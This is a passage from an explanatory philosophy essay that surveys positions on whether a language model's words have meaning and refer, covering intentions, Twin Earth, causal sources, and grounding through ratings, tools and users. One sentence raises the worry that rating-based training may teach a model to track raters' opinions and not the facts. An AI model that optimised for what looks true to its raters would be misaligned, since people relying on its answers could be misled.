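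Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that a string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, so nothing about the string itself gives it one meaning. Conventions narrow down the possible meanings, but what a speaker means still depends on which convention she follows. "There's something in the boot" is about a car if Sita is speaking British English and about footwear if she is speaking Canadian English. She needn't think about this explicitly. She has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept led her to say it.

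Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models have nothing like this. Before a model processes text, a program splits it into short pieces, which often aren't meaningful units. Each piece gets a number and then a vector, or embedding, and they say "bat" gets the same vector whichever bat the text is about. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or proteins, and nothing inside it marks its data as words.

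Mandelkern and Linzen disagree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about the vectors. They cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model, which found that its vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. The two claims concern different stages of the calculation. Models of this kind start with the same vector for every "bat", but each layer of the network changes it to suit the words around it, and the output depends on the changed vector. So a model may well have one state for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and the first may lead it to write "bat". This is quite close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of what it is for Sita to mean the animal. They would presumably answer that the model's states carry information about words, not about bats. If so, the question becomes whether the states that play the part of intentions in a model are about anything.

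Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people can learn things from text that, on their view, means nothing. They think readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model replies that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only then would the reply be relevant and true.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's words have a more genuine meaning, derived from its training texts. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing, and they think a model does something comparable when it assembles intelligible new sentences out of old words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about photocopies, because a photocopier preserves what Carson meant, but they argue that a model doesn't preserve meaning. They imagine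 that people had written exactly the same strings in a language with English grammar but quite different meanings. Training would have given the model the same internal settings and outputs, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to meaning.

That conclusion may be right, but the model's words could still refer. On an externalist view, two speakers can be internally identical and still refer to different things, as Oscar and his twin do.

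### Borrowing the designers' intentions

The essay that criticises Koch agrees that words need a purpose behind them, but it attributes that purpose to the people who built the model. A father and son both called Samuel share an email account, and both get automatic messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either man when the program sent it. Likewise, a thermostat that displays the right temperature is doing what its designers meant it to do. According to the essay, a language model's designers meant it to give true and relevant answers in ordinary language, and its words refer because they succeeded. The words of an identical model that came together by accident, like Swampman, wouldn't refer to anything.

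The comparison with the bank helps show that a general intention can be enough. A model's designers have never heard of most of the people it mentions, so they can't have intended each name to refer to its bearer. But the bank's general intention works only because each message has a reliable link to one of the two men, through the form he filled in. In a language model, the only comparable link runs through the training texts. The essay denies that training connects the model to what the texts' authors referred to in the way Koch supposes, but its account seems to need something very like Koch's mechanism for the designers' intention to pick out Peano and not Gödel.

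### Function, causes and inference

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière dispute the third step, that a model has had no dealings with the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) they start with the model's internal states and explain what these represent by their functions, much as teleosemantics does. Learning to predict text may give a model's states only functions that concern text. But companies usually train their models further on people's ratings of their answers. If raters mark down an answer that says water boils at 50 °C, training favours states that fit the facts about water. Those states may then acquire the function of tracking water.

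Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks this leads to absurd results. If a model is already so good that the ratings don't change it, the rated model would refer and an identical unrated copy wouldn't. But anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument already allows identical speakers to differ in reference, so this result isn't absurd by itself. Selection can also give something a function by keeping it unchanged. Eyes that already work well still have the function of seeing, because animals with worse eyes tend to leave fewer offspring.

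The human simulator problem is a more serious worry. Raters reward what looks true to them, so their ratings may not determine whether a state's function is to track water or to track the raters' opinions.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop intentions and minds from the account of reference. Their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* argues that theories of reference include features that merely happen to be true of people, and that we should look for the more abstract pattern underneath. They adapt Evans's idea of a dominant source, which he applied to speakers' beliefs, and propose that an AI's word can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the relevant information in its training. Koch suggests that this information could be statistics about which words surround a name. Most of what surrounds "Peano" in the training texts presumably comes from Peano himself, by way of many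 other people.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of men are called Muhammad. Either no one man is the dominant source for that name, or the famous boxer is, in which case a program that reports another Muhammad's credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a problem if a model stores one file for each spelling, but the evidence about ambiguous words suggests that it can distinguish people who share a name. Their other objection, that most effects don't represent their causes, is harder to answer. Smoke, for example, doesn't refer to the fire that produced it. Cappelen and Dever therefore need to explain what makes a cause a referent, and they can't appeal to a speaker's intention.

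Some philosophers and linguists separate meaning from reference. Søgaard counts Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from the internalist side, among those who credit models with *inferential* meaning only. A model can learn from text that cars are vehicles and that water is a liquid, because these are relations between words. On this view, a model can have inferential meaning even if its word "water" doesn't refer to the liquid in rivers.

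Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a language model's words have even inferential meaning. The best case for inferential meaning is a logical word such as "and", whose meaning seems to be the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are. But an electrical switch that closes only when two buttons are down follows a rule of the same form, and nothing in the switch means "and". In their view, the rule gives a word the meaning of "and" only if the sentences it joins already mean something. Even if a model's words had inferential meaning, that wouldn't settle what "water" refers to, since Oscar and his twin would draw the same inferences.

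Søgaard thinks models have both sorts of meaning. He sorts positions in the debate by their answers to four yes-or-no questions, and finds that people have defended only five of the sixteen possible combinations. He defends a sixth, in which chains of speakers fix the reference of some words, such as names, and a model's internal picture of the world fixes the reference of others, such as colour words. As evidence for the internal picture, he points out that programs can match the words of two languages without a dictionary, using only the way a model arranges them. This would be very hard to explain if models had learned only relations between words. But he calls the reference this evidence supports "weak", meaning a match with some other representation of the world rather than with the world itself.

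The positions differ mainly in which step of the argument about borrowing they reject:

| View | What it rejects or accepts | Do a model's words refer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | question whether models lack the slight intention that borrowing requires | plausibly |
| Koch | rejects the claim that borrowing requires an intention | yes, for names and many general words |
| Cappelen and Dever | reject the claim that reference requires any intention | yes, in many cases |
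| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | rejects the assumption that the intention must be the model's own | yes |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | reject the claim that a model has had no dealings with the world | yes, at least after training on people's ratings |
| Søgaard | holds that both chains of speakers and a model's internal picture can connect it to the world | yes |
| Ostertag | accepts that intentions are probably necessary and doubts that models have them | nobody has shown that they do |
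| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | accept the whole argument | no |

The first of the two steps about intentions looks weaker than the second. Koch gives a good reason to think that Kripke's intention matters because of what it does, and that something else could do the same job. Whether training does that job well enough is less certain and probably depends on how much of people's use of a word a model has picked up.

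### Cameras, tools and users

Much of this debate concerns models that learn only from text. Many current systems also take in images, operate other software and talk with users for hours. The third step of the argument, that a model has had no dealings with the things it talks about, is much less plausible for these systems.

Koch thinks that a text-only model could introduce a new name only by describing its bearer. A model with a camera could introduce one by pointing. If Bob shows it a stray dog and it suggests the name "Biscuit", the name seems to refer to that dog from then on, whatever the model's training texts contained. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. With a periscope, the octopus would receive more patterns but could still treat coconuts as shapes that tend to turn up near certain words.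 For its states to be about coconuts, it would have to use what it saw to get things right about them.

Tools can make what a language model says depend on what is there. Suppose a model runs a reservoir. It predicts the water level, reads a sensor, and corrects its estimate if the prediction was wrong. If someone drained the reservoir, the model would stop reporting water there. Putnam complained that his imagined machine would talk about apples in the same way whether or not there were any, but that complaint doesn't apply to this model.

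Users can also correct the model. If it confuses two people with the same name, Bob can tell it which one he meant, and it can continue talking about the right one. Mandelkern and Linzen took ordinary conversation as some evidence that a model belongs to a speech community, and such corrections strengthen that evidence.

None of this answers Hattiangadi and Schoubye unless it also gives the model intentions. A system behaves more as if it had intentions when it pursues a goal through many steps, checks its progress and changes its plan than when it only completes sentences. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that people already say a robot arm intends to pick up a cup, but this may be only a manner of speaking.

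As Koch notes, most chatbots don't learn permanently from their conversations, so a name that one picks up from a user keeps its reference only within that chat. This could matter if engineers took the reservoir system to Twin Earth and gave it a reservoir of XYZ. If the system borrowed "water" from people on Earth, it would be mistaken to call the XYZ "water" in its first week, just as Bob would be. After forty years, Bob's word may well refer to XYZ. But if nobody had retrained the system or let it keep notes, it would have learned nothing lasting from XYZ, and its word would probably still refer to H2O. If the engineers retrained it each year on its own records, its word could shift in reference as Bob's does, perhaps sooner.

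### Referring to water and knowing about it

Luke refers to Peano despite believing almost nothing true about him. If Koch is right, a poor early language model that wrote "water is a kind of bird" could likewise have referred to water and said something false about it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that answers every question in a chemistry exam correctly still hasn't referred to water. So the accuracy of a model's answers doesn't show whether its words refer.

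If the AI studying Bob can borrow his word, it can say "by 'water', Bob means water" and be right. It doesn't need to know any chemistry or have a theory of reference to do this. But the sentence is no more informative than when Bob says it himself, so the AI could refer to exactly what Bob refers to and still have to find out what that is.
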